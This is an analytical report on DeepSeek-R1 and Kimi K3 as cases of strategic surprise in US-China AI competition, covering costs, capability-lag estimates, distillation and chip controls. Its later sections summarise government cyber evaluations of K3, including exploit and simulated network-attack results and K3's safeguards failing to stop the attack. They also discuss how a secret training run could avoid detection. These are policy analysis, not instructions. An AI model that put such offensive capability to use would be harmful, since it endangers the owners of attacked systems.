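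R1 roughly equaled o1 in math and programming contests but was weaker on factual questions. Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025) that R1 was a breakthrough in catching up nimbly, not in capability.

### What the $5.6 million covered

Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from DeepSeek's report that training V3 had cost roughly $5.6 million. The company added the cost of R1 in a revised paper that *Nature* published in September.

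| Stage | Hours of H800 chip use | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training cost comes to $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. R1's figure is low because its training started from the finished V3, so the combined total of about $5.9 million is a fairer estimate of R1's cost.

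Even that sum covers only what it would cost to rent the chips for the successful runs. It leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, and DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and trial runs from the V3 figure. Goodrich cites outside estimates closer to $100 million once engineering and other accumulated costs are included.

Commentators often compare DeepSeek's training cost with the entire budgets of American companies. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* offers a closer comparison, the estimated $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4o. On that estimate, DeepSeek was about 14 times cheaper, which is impressive but far smaller than the difference between millions and billions. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a similarly modest figure of $2.75 million for a smaller open model, at the same price per GPU-hour. It also reports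 calendar time, because a single dollar figure leaves out much of the work.

Some lawmakers doubted DeepSeek's claims. In the last week of January, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether the model was as powerful as the company said, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Anyone could download the model and test its abilities, and anyone can check the reported chip-hours with arithmetic.

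V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes about six calculations per active weight per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed, which is normal for a well-run system. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts a similar total, about 2.5 million chip-hours, from different assumptions. Neither calculation can show how many failed runs came first, but the published run was feasible and fit the known rules for how much computing a model needs.

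In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability had been falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training a model comparable to DeepSeek's V3 nine to twelve months before V3 appeared, so he considered V3's severalfold lower cost to be in line with that trend. In his view, R1 added a training step that several companies were already exploring.

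Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favors strict export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement, but the arithmetic supports his claim about cost. He also conceded that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese, which had never happened before and is the point that matters most for strategic surprise.

### Which assumption failed?

Langan Riekhof and Lin use R1 as their model case of strategic technological surprise. They think it overturned the assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale, and they call this error a failure of imagination. China watchers assumed that better AI always requires better chips and did not consider that Chinese engineers might find another way to improve AI.

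The engineering supports this reading. Nvidia had met the 2022 rules by slowing the connections between H800 chips, so DeepSeek designed its software around the slower connections. It scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. It also stored many numbers in a shorter format, which sped up the calculations and saved memory. In *DeepSeek* (2025), a set of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum judges that the lack of better chips probably drove these improvements. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that programmers had known for decades how to tailor software to particular hardware. The practice had fallen out of favor because chips got faster and cheaper.

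But "failure of imagination" is too strong if it means nobody considered the possibility. The Bloomberg column had described exactly this outcome half a year earlier, and V2 had demonstrated part of it. The two authors also offer a second explanation, that officials rarely talked with the academic and industry researchers who had a more accurate picture. This explanation has better support because the information was in print.

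R1 was also a weaker test of export controls than many commentators thought. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip it could buy legally under the 2022 rules before Washington banned it. Goodrich thinks an earlier ban might have left DeepSeek with its older A100s and made the work slower and harder. The release showed that China could train a competitive model without the newest chips, but it did not disprove the belief that a developer with more chips has an advantage. DeepSeek's founder called access to chips the company's biggest challenge. After the release, the company had to stop registering new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich suspects it lacked the chips to serve more users.

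The dispute over the controls depends partly on facts that outsiders don't know. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, divides commentators into "downplayers", who suspect that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips, and "hypers", who think it innovated around the controls, evaded them or both. If the downplayers are right, R1 shows a failure of enforcement more than a mistaken theory of AI progress.

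DeepSeek may also have benefited from American models. OpenAI said it had evidence of possible misuse of its service. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it collected to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such material in the final phase of V3's main training. If V3 learned much from those answers, R1 is weaker evidence of what a laboratory can do on its own.

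Many Americans also assumed that China's best scientists trained in the United States. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence, had an assistant trace the 223 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. She found usable records for 201, and more than half of those 201 had never trained outside China. An observer who looked only for expertise from the United States would have underrated DeepSeek, just as Americans who credited spies and captured Germans for the Soviet bomb underrated Soviet scientists.

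Finally, the American lead was smaller than expected. Goodrich says Americans thought they were two years ahead, but he now puts the gap at three to six months. Manning thought it was six months at most. In Lanir's terms, misjudging the lead was a situational surprise, while wrongly believing that chips set a firm limit on what China could build was closer to a fundamental one.

### Who was surprised?

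The sell-off by investors is the clearest evidence of surprise. What they had misjudged is less clear, since the cost that alarmed them had been public for a month. They feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Goodrich calls the panic mostly a misunderstanding, because DeepSeek already had a good deal of computing power and would need a larger number of powerful chips to keep advancing. Prices partly recovered that week, and Nvidia's shares later rose far higher, according to Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later*. The fall was therefore a poor measure of R1's importance. Zegart also sees in it the danger that a rival might one day announce a breakthrough, true or false, to damage a company or shake a market.

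Most of the AI researchers who commented said they had expected R1. Manning wrote in February 2025 that it was no surprise to anyone actively following open-source AI, citing the November preview and the December cost figures. On a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast, Zegart recalled a meeting at Stanford a couple of weeks after the news broke, where none of the AI faculty had been surprised. The host, Elizabeth Economy, had heard the same from people at American AI companies. Yejin Choi, another Stanford computer scientist, reasoned that once o1 had proved a solution existed, others would eventually find it. The Los Alamos scientists used the same reasoning in 1945 to argue that other countries would soon build a bomb.

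All of this testimony dates from after the event, and none of these people cites a 2024 forecast that a Chinese laboratory would equal o1 by January 2025. Much of it comes from a small circle at Stanford. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite Zegart's podcast to show that policymakers were shocked and the Stanford collection to show that researchers were calm, so their paper adds little independent evidence on either point. But in the same collection, the bioengineer Russ Altman called the savings from better software "unexpected", and The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek had caught many researchers off guard. Specialists probably expected DeepSeek to catch up, but not all of them expected it so soon or so cheaply.

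Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*. They were probably sincere, since officials seldom gain by admitting that a rival surprised them. But Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said that her company had told members of the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it was four to six months ahead, as The Washington Times (2025) reported in a companion piece. R1's timing fit that estimate, as it appeared a little over four months after the first version of o1. Still, an official could easily have taken the estimate as reassurance that America was ahead.

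The evidence about the intelligence agencies is the weakest. Zegart said on the podcast that R1 surprised the CIA, but gave no details. The Cipher Brief notes that outsiders can hardly know, because most of the agencies' work is classified. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024, so they knew of it, but this doesn't show that anyone had assessed it.

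There are institutional reasons to believe Zegart. In an article for Fox News, she and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, wrote that American spy agencies had always looked abroad and never learned to compare foreign technology with America's own. According to Newsio (2025), Warner later said that the agencies had seriously expanded their spying on AI and semiconductors only in the past two to three years. Still, an agency may have written an accurate warning that nobody read.

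### A near miss

Rice and Zegart called DeepSeek a "near-miss", a surprise unlikely to give China a sustained advantage, but warned that the United States might not be so lucky next time. Aviation investigators study near misses to find faults before they kill anyone, and R1 revealed a fault in the American warning system. If officials overlooked a company that published its methods, they would probably do worse at spotting one that kept its methods secret.

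Their forecast about which side would hold the advantage has held up so far. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American developers could apply them with more computing power. A year later, according to Tufts University, American companies still led in chips, model quality and sales. Their suggestion that disaster was close is weaker. R1 equaled a model that OpenAI had already released, so even if DeepSeek had kept R1 secret, it would not have put China ahead.

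Zegart has since argued that the more important race is to get the world to adopt one's models, and free models appeal to poorer countries. Manning expected more American companies to build products on Chinese models. In Langan Riekhof and Lin's scheme, wide adoption of Chinese models would be a surprise of diffusion. Such surprises take years to unfold, so one year of American leadership in quality and sales is not enough to rule one out.

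Washington's immediate response was alarmed but limited. The Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reported that Representative John Moolenaar called for stronger export controls and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found members of both parties alarmed but unable to agree on what to do. In August 2025, Budd, Cassidy and Cornyn (2025), in *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model*, were still asking the Commerce Department to investigate. By contrast, in the year after Sputnik, Washington created ARPA and NASA and passed a billion-dollar education law.

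The weak response to R1 proves little on its own, but the release also did not shift the balance of advantage much, although it changed how far ahead Americans believed they were.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

On January 26, 2025, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria argues that R1 was in some ways the bigger event. Few people in 1957, he argues, thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that had excelled cheaply in what he considers the most important technology of the future, despite years of American efforts to hold China back.

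In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Yasir Atalan rejects the "Sputnik moment" label. The Soviets built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and research. He also sees AI as a continuing contest in which each side builds on the other's published work, so no single release can settle it. Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI, a British defense institute, reserves the term for China surpassing the United States. He suggests this could happen slowly, if Chinese companies put AI to better use across the economy, or suddenly, if a different approach such as brain-inspired AI succeeded.

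The two sides mostly answer different questions. Atalan and Roberts are right that China had not overtaken anyone, since R1 came after o1, whereas Sputnik was the first satellite. Andreessen and Zakaria are also right that Americans lost confidence in a lead they had taken for granted. Goodrich thought it was too early to decide, but said a wake-up call would be welcome if it led to more investment in American research.

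Some analysts also think the surprise was deliberate. Atalan thinks the Chinese government probably orchestrated the launch of R1 and three other Chinese models before the Lunar New Year, and Langan Riekhof and Lin list China among perpetrators who mostly meant to catch a rival off guard. The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release, but Goodrich describes the company as an outlier without strong ties to the state and says the date may have been a coincidence. A company might also want to finish work before a long holiday. And a government planning a surprise is unlikely to have let the company release a preview in November and publish its costs in December.

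### The closest historical pattern

Signals lost in noise is the historical pattern that fits R1 least well. Analysts in 1941 had to piece together fragments that a rival was trying to hide, whereas DeepSeek published its most important signals in detail and in English, and the people who read them understood them. The large number of Chinese models may explain why a busy official overlooked V2 in mid-2024, but it hardly explains why the V3 report attracted so little notice that December.

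A wrong preconception explains more of that silence. Anyone who believed that export controls had put frontier AI out of China's reach could dismiss V3's low cost as propaganda or an accounting trick, as Israeli analysts in 1973 dismissed the troops at the canal as an exercise. The comparison is imperfect, because the Concept misled a whole intelligence service, while many American researchers in 2024 had never believed that export controls would hold China back.

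The release therefore best fits the pattern of Sputnik, a public shock over something specialists already knew. In 1957, however, the specialists worked for the government and had told the president, whereas in 2025 they worked mainly in universities and companies, and what they knew does not seem to have reached the officials responsible for policy. In Ikani's terms, the analysis was good but the delivery failed. This conclusion rests on unclassified evidence. If records later show that an agency sent the White House an accurate assessment of V3 in December 2024, the failure was in how officials received it, and the case would support Betts's view that decision makers are usually at fault.

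## Did the Kimi K3 release of July 2026 repeat the pattern?

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, set off the same kind of alarm as DeepSeek-R1. Tests soon disproved commentators' claims that China had caught up with the United States in AI. But K3 did arrive earlier than the record of Chinese models suggested, and on one broad measure it cut the American lead from about seven months to about four and a half.

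### Expectations before the release

On May 1, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released a week earlier. CAISI estimated that the model's capabilities trailed those of the best American models by about eight months. Its overall performance was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

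DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The difference came from the choice of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, and two were not public. V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of math contest problems, about as well as the best American models. But it scored only 44 percent on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

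The official estimate was already falling before K3 appeared. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 8, compared a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai with an American model six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older.

About a week before K3's release, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes this line and reports that Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee, thinks Western policy and investment are based on the assumption that computing power determines capability. DeepSeek's R1 had cast doubt on that assumption 18 months earlier.

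### The alarm in July

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any open-weight model before it. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, first offered K3 as an online service and later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot conceded in its announcement that K3 trailed the two strongest American models on sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

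Many commentators were less careful. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited K3's rankings on Arena, a website where users compare different models' outputs. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Donald Trump, used the release to argue against regulating American companies, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows how you lose the AI race* reported that the scientist Gary Marcus wanted a congressional investigation. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese AI, according to DW.

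In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, and he put the new gap at a matter of weeks (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). He sounded less certain when he spoke to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

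Investors reacted much more calmly than in January 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that Google's shares fell 4.4 percent in a day and Nvidia's a little over 2 percent. Nvidia had lost 17 percent in a day after R1.

### How good was K3?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a good result on a hard test counts for more than the same result on an easy one. Mowshowitz reported a preliminary, unofficial score for K3 that lay exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

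K3's official score in Epoch AI's data is 157.3, with a 90 percent confidence range of 154.7 to 159.7. K3 had not caught up with Fable 5, the best American model in the data when K3 came out, which scored 162.5. But K3's official score was almost two points above the preliminary estimate of 155.5 that the blogger scaling01 (2026) used in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so describing K3 as "exactly on the trend" slightly understated its performance.

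Epoch's data allow a rough check of whether K3 was ahead of the trend. Starting with R1, eleven Chinese models had raised the best Chinese score by May 2026. A straight line through their scores predicts about 153 for mid-July 2026, and a line through only the five from 2026 predicts about 155. K3 scored higher than both, reaching its level about five months earlier than the first line predicts and six weeks earlier than the second. An observer who had noticed Chinese developers' recent acceleration would have been only slightly surprised.

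K3's results also varied greatly from one skill to another.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| Code Arena: Frontend (web page design), rating | 1,679 | 1,631 |

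CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests behind the first three rows and published the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American average of 76 percent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into an attack. K3 never achieved a full exploit, the worst outcome, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

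The American models in this comparison were the best available for hacking, and the testers had switched off their outer safeguards. Ordinary commercial models scored much closer to K3. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 41 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 38 percent on the same benchmark. Scores from the two reports are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21 to 24 percent between them.

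In the network test, a model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete an attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable publicly released American models. The network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

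The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports both the mathematics result and K3's best-known success, which was becoming the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for web page design. If the ratings follow the Elo formula used in chess, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means users would prefer its page about 57 percent of the time.

K3 also came first on a benchmark of legal work and, according to scaling01, matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill matters for the race because faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

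Cost mattered less than it had with R1. The Decoder reports that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. K3's price per word was well below Sol's, but K3 used many more words to reach an answer.

### Four months or seven?

Fedasiuk estimated a capability lag of weeks, CAISI estimated eight months and Mowshowitz six. The estimates differ partly because they concern different models, but the choice of method alone can change the result by several months.

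Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, which it reported as a four-month lag. This roughly compares China with the United States, since most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. About 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later.

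Most of the difference comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty. It recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even though it is probably still a little worse when it only just meets that threshold. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The remaining month probably reflects the difference between a smooth trend and actual release dates.

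Those dates are unevenly spaced, so the lag jumps. On July 15 the best Chinese score was 153.6, set by Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in May. American models had first passed that score on December 11, 2025, so the lag was about seven months. The next day K3 raised the best Chinese score to 157.3, which American models had first passed on March 5. The lag fell to 4.4 months, though Chinese laboratories were no more capable than the day before. It would then grow by a day every day until another Chinese model set a record, so the lag is lowest when measured on the day of a big Chinese release.

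The lag can even look like only weeks if one counts from a convenient model. K3 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier. But Opus 4.8 was not the best American model even on the day it was released. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had come out five weeks before Opus 4.8 and scored four points higher.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the choice of dates. scaling01 used two methods to measure K3's lag on both the Epoch index and an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. One method finds the American models with scores just above and just below K3's and counts the time since their releases. The other compares trend lines through each country's best models.

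| Index | Nearest American models | Trend lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The Epoch figures were based on K3's preliminary score, but the official one falls between the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model works as an agent, and K3 is strong at both. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar slant, with 24 tests of vision or agent work, none of hacking or biology, and no serious mathematics.

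The Artificial Analysis figures are useful to a company choosing a model for everyday work. A government worried about cyberattacks or AI that speeds up research needs the broader index and separate tests of the skills it fears. Both would find an estimate hard to interpret without knowing which benchmarks and counting rule produced it.

All these figures measure how long ago American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now. A government may care more about how long its rival will take to match its current best model. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organizations. By extending the Chinese trend line on the Epoch index, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The projection assumes steady progress and uses an estimated score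 for Mythos Preview, but it shows that a rival measured as five months behind may need more than five months to catch up.

Published estimates of the lag probably also understate the American lead. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading American companies do not always release their best models. Anthropic's employees, for example, had been using Mythos Preview since February.

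### Copied answers and foreign chips

K3 revived an argument over whether Chinese companies were making their own progress or copying American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicit distillation, or training on the outputs of its model Claude without permission. Axios put the alleged scale at millions of exchanges with American models. Beijing called such claims groundless, according to *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026).

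Mowshowitz is confident that Moonshot distilled Claude, probably Fable 5, but thinks this explains only part of K3's ability. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also concluded that distillation alone could not explain K3's results. The dates support them, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 was released. Fable 5's answers could have shaped the last stages of K3's training, but hardly the long first stage, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

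K3 did badly at both hacking and expert mathematics, perhaps because it is worse at long chains of difficult reasoning. That is a simpler explanation than distillation, which may account for the hacking result alone. Fable 5 refuses many hacking requests, so a company that trained on its answers would collect few good examples of hacking, however well its model learned ordinary programming. But Fable 5 does not refuse expert mathematics, so its refusals would not explain K3's weakness there.

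Florian Brand, an engineer at the American company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that the worries about distillation were overblown (*Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*). Distillation is common, and American companies do it too. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's earlier K2.5 to train its Inkling model, and the coding company Cursor built a product on K2.5 itself. But Moonshot offers K2.5 openly, whereas Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude.

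The role of restricted chips is harder to judge, because Moonshot has not disclosed what hardware it used. The company is a partner of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates Huawei's best chip slightly below the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and says much of China's useful computing power comes from smuggled Nvidia chips and legal imports of weaker ones. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says some of the export controls are pointless because Chinese companies can easily rent chips in other countries. He also credits Moonshot's small, talented team with making up for much of its shortage of computing power.

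Moonshot says that design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its K2 model at turning computing power into ability. Outsiders were able to check DeepSeek's figures for V3, but they cannot check this claim the same way without knowing how much text Moonshot trained on. DeepSeek V4 offers better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that V4 took about 10²⁵ calculations to train and, much more speculatively, that GPT-5 took almost seven times as many. CAISI found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. If the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, the rate that Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated in 2025 for costs, it would fall by a factor of about 2.5 in eight months. Better engineering, distillation or an error in the GPT-5 estimate would have to account for the rest of the nearly sevenfold difference.

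SemiAnalysis's statement was therefore literally correct, since K3 did not reach the frontier, but anyone who took it to mean that Chinese companies would stay far behind was wrong. A shortage of computing power can also limit a laboratory after training. Somaia thinks a small, skilled laboratory can build a model near the frontier even if it cannot run the model for many customers.

### The lag in December 2026

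No later Chinese model had passed K3 by September 1, when Epoch's data end. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came closest, scoring 156.4 in August. No American model had passed Fable 5 either, although the trend since September 2024 pointed to an American score of about 169 by early December.

American models first passed K3's level on March 5, so if no Chinese model had improved on K3 by December 5, the lag would have been nine months. Chinese companies kept releasing models in the fall, so the actual lag was probably shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. K3's lag of 4.4 months was near the bottom of that range but did not last.

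### What had observers learned since R1?

The US government had learned the most. CAISI did not publish an evaluation of DeepSeek's models until September 2025, eight months after R1, but it and its British counterpart reported on K3 within a week, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. CAISI had already tested Moonshot's K2 Thinking model in November 2025, when it found it the most capable Chinese model so far and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level.

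Some outside experts were also better prepared. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, judged that K3 was about where he expected Chinese models to be. But K3 surprised many people in Washington, according to Chow, even though CAISI had published its lower estimate for GLM-5.2 eight days earlier. Those people had counted on a fixed lag of six to 12 months, but that figure was an average, and the lag had already been as short as four months.

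The loudest claims came in the first two days, when the main evidence was Arena's rankings and Moonshot's own benchmarks. People had also judged too early with R1's training cost. In Ikani's terms, analysis and delivery had improved since January 2025, but reception was now the weak point, because faster testing helps only if politicians and journalists wait for the results.

K3 was not a strategic surprise, since it gave China no capability that American companies lacked and came at most a few months early. Its effect on third parties may matter more, because it was a stronger hacking tool than any earlier open-weight model CAISI had tested, and anyone with enough chips can now run a copy without Moonshot's supervision. K3 also made a surprise through diffusion more likely, because companies and governments can run it on their own systems.

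Mowshowitz lists ten releases between R1 and K3, nearly all Chinese, that could have set off a similar panic. If people announce the end of the American lead each time, the cry-wolf effect may cause officials to dismiss the claim when it is true.

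## Which rival AI breakthroughs could arrive with little warning, and how long would a lead last?

A rival's new training method, secret model or new way of using an existing model could arrive with much less warning than DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, which came from companies that publicize their work, because outsiders can see little of the preparation. Chipmaking advances more slowly and is easier to follow. A lead in AI software would probably last about a year or less. That is long enough to use it to break into computer networks, but too short to rebuild an army around it.

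The periods of notice below are rough judgments from past cases.

| Route to surprise | Earliest traces | Likely notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much cheaper training | Research papers; prices that known methods cannot explain | None to a few months |
| A secret training run | Chip purchases, construction, power use | A year or more for a new computing center, almost none for the run |
| Better domestic chipmaking | Patents, recruitment, trade in used equipment | Several years |
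| An unreleased model that speeds up AI research | Chips moved from customers to research; unusually fast releases | None to a few months |
| A new use of existing models | Technical papers, military exercises | Often none before the first use |

### A much cheaper way to train

Training efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Small improvements accumulate every year, and forecasters can allow for them, but a single large one would be harder to foresee. If computing needs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated for costs, a method that cut them tenfold overnight would equal about 20 months of ordinary progress. A laboratory with a fifth of its competitor's chips would then have the equivalent of twice the competitor's supply. It would keep that advantage until the competitor learned the method and used it on its larger stock of chips.

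No Chinese release, including V3 and K3, has yet demonstrated a gain that large. The best precedent for a sudden jump is the arrival of American reasoning models in the fall of 2024. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes an immediate improvement on many difficult problems. It also cites AlphaGo, a 2016 program that mastered the board game Go far earlier than many experts had thought possible.

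A new method requires no new buildings or power lines, so the clearest outside sign of one would be a model that was better or cheaper than its developer's chips should allow. Outsiders would see that sign only when the developer released the model. Papers may describe parts of the method earlier, as DeepSeek's did in 2024, but an analyst would have to pick them out from many others that led nowhere.

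### A training run that nobody announces

A government could also train a large model in secret. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, covers the debate over the effects of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In his essay, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that a few companies supply the specialized chips and outsiders can observe a large computing center's construction and energy use.

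Activity inside the data center is much harder to observe. The owner can switch an existing center from serving customers to training models, and a foreign company may be running it. Brundage doubts that observers can distinguish military from civilian computing by outside signs alone.

Larger training runs are harder to pass off as ordinary business. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training V3, 10,000 of them would finish a run the size of DeepSeek V4's, about 10²⁵ calculations, in about five weeks. A run ten times as large would occupy 10,000 chips for 11 months, or 100,000 chips for five weeks. A country that is catching up can therefore keep a run secret more easily than one that hopes to overtake its rival through computing power alone. A secret run would be hardest to detect if it used a much more efficient method.

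No secret Chinese effort to train a frontier model has come to light. Companies have good reason to publicize a strong model because they want customers and recruits. A state program might lack that incentive, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests in the RAND collection that China could see secrecy as a way to gain an early advantage. Beijing has already hidden a major chipmaking engineering project until well after its prototype was running.

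### China's chipmaking machines

The best AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. If China could build EUV machines in quantity, export controls would lose much of their effect.

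According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), engineers in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. The team consisted of former ASML engineers, and recruits worked under false names. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In April 2025, when the prototype probably already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years".

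Some of the evidence was public. A team under ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight EUV patents in 18 months, a state institute was offering lithography researchers uncapped salaries, and old ASML equipment was on sale at Chinese auctions. This evidence showed that work was under way but not whether it had succeeded, and Reuters learned that the machine worked only from insiders.

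False and exaggerated reports made the evidence harder to interpret. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes years of false rumors about Chinese advances and calls EUV "firmly out of reach" for China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 people in the industry ridiculed a rumor that an ASML EUV machine had reached the country.

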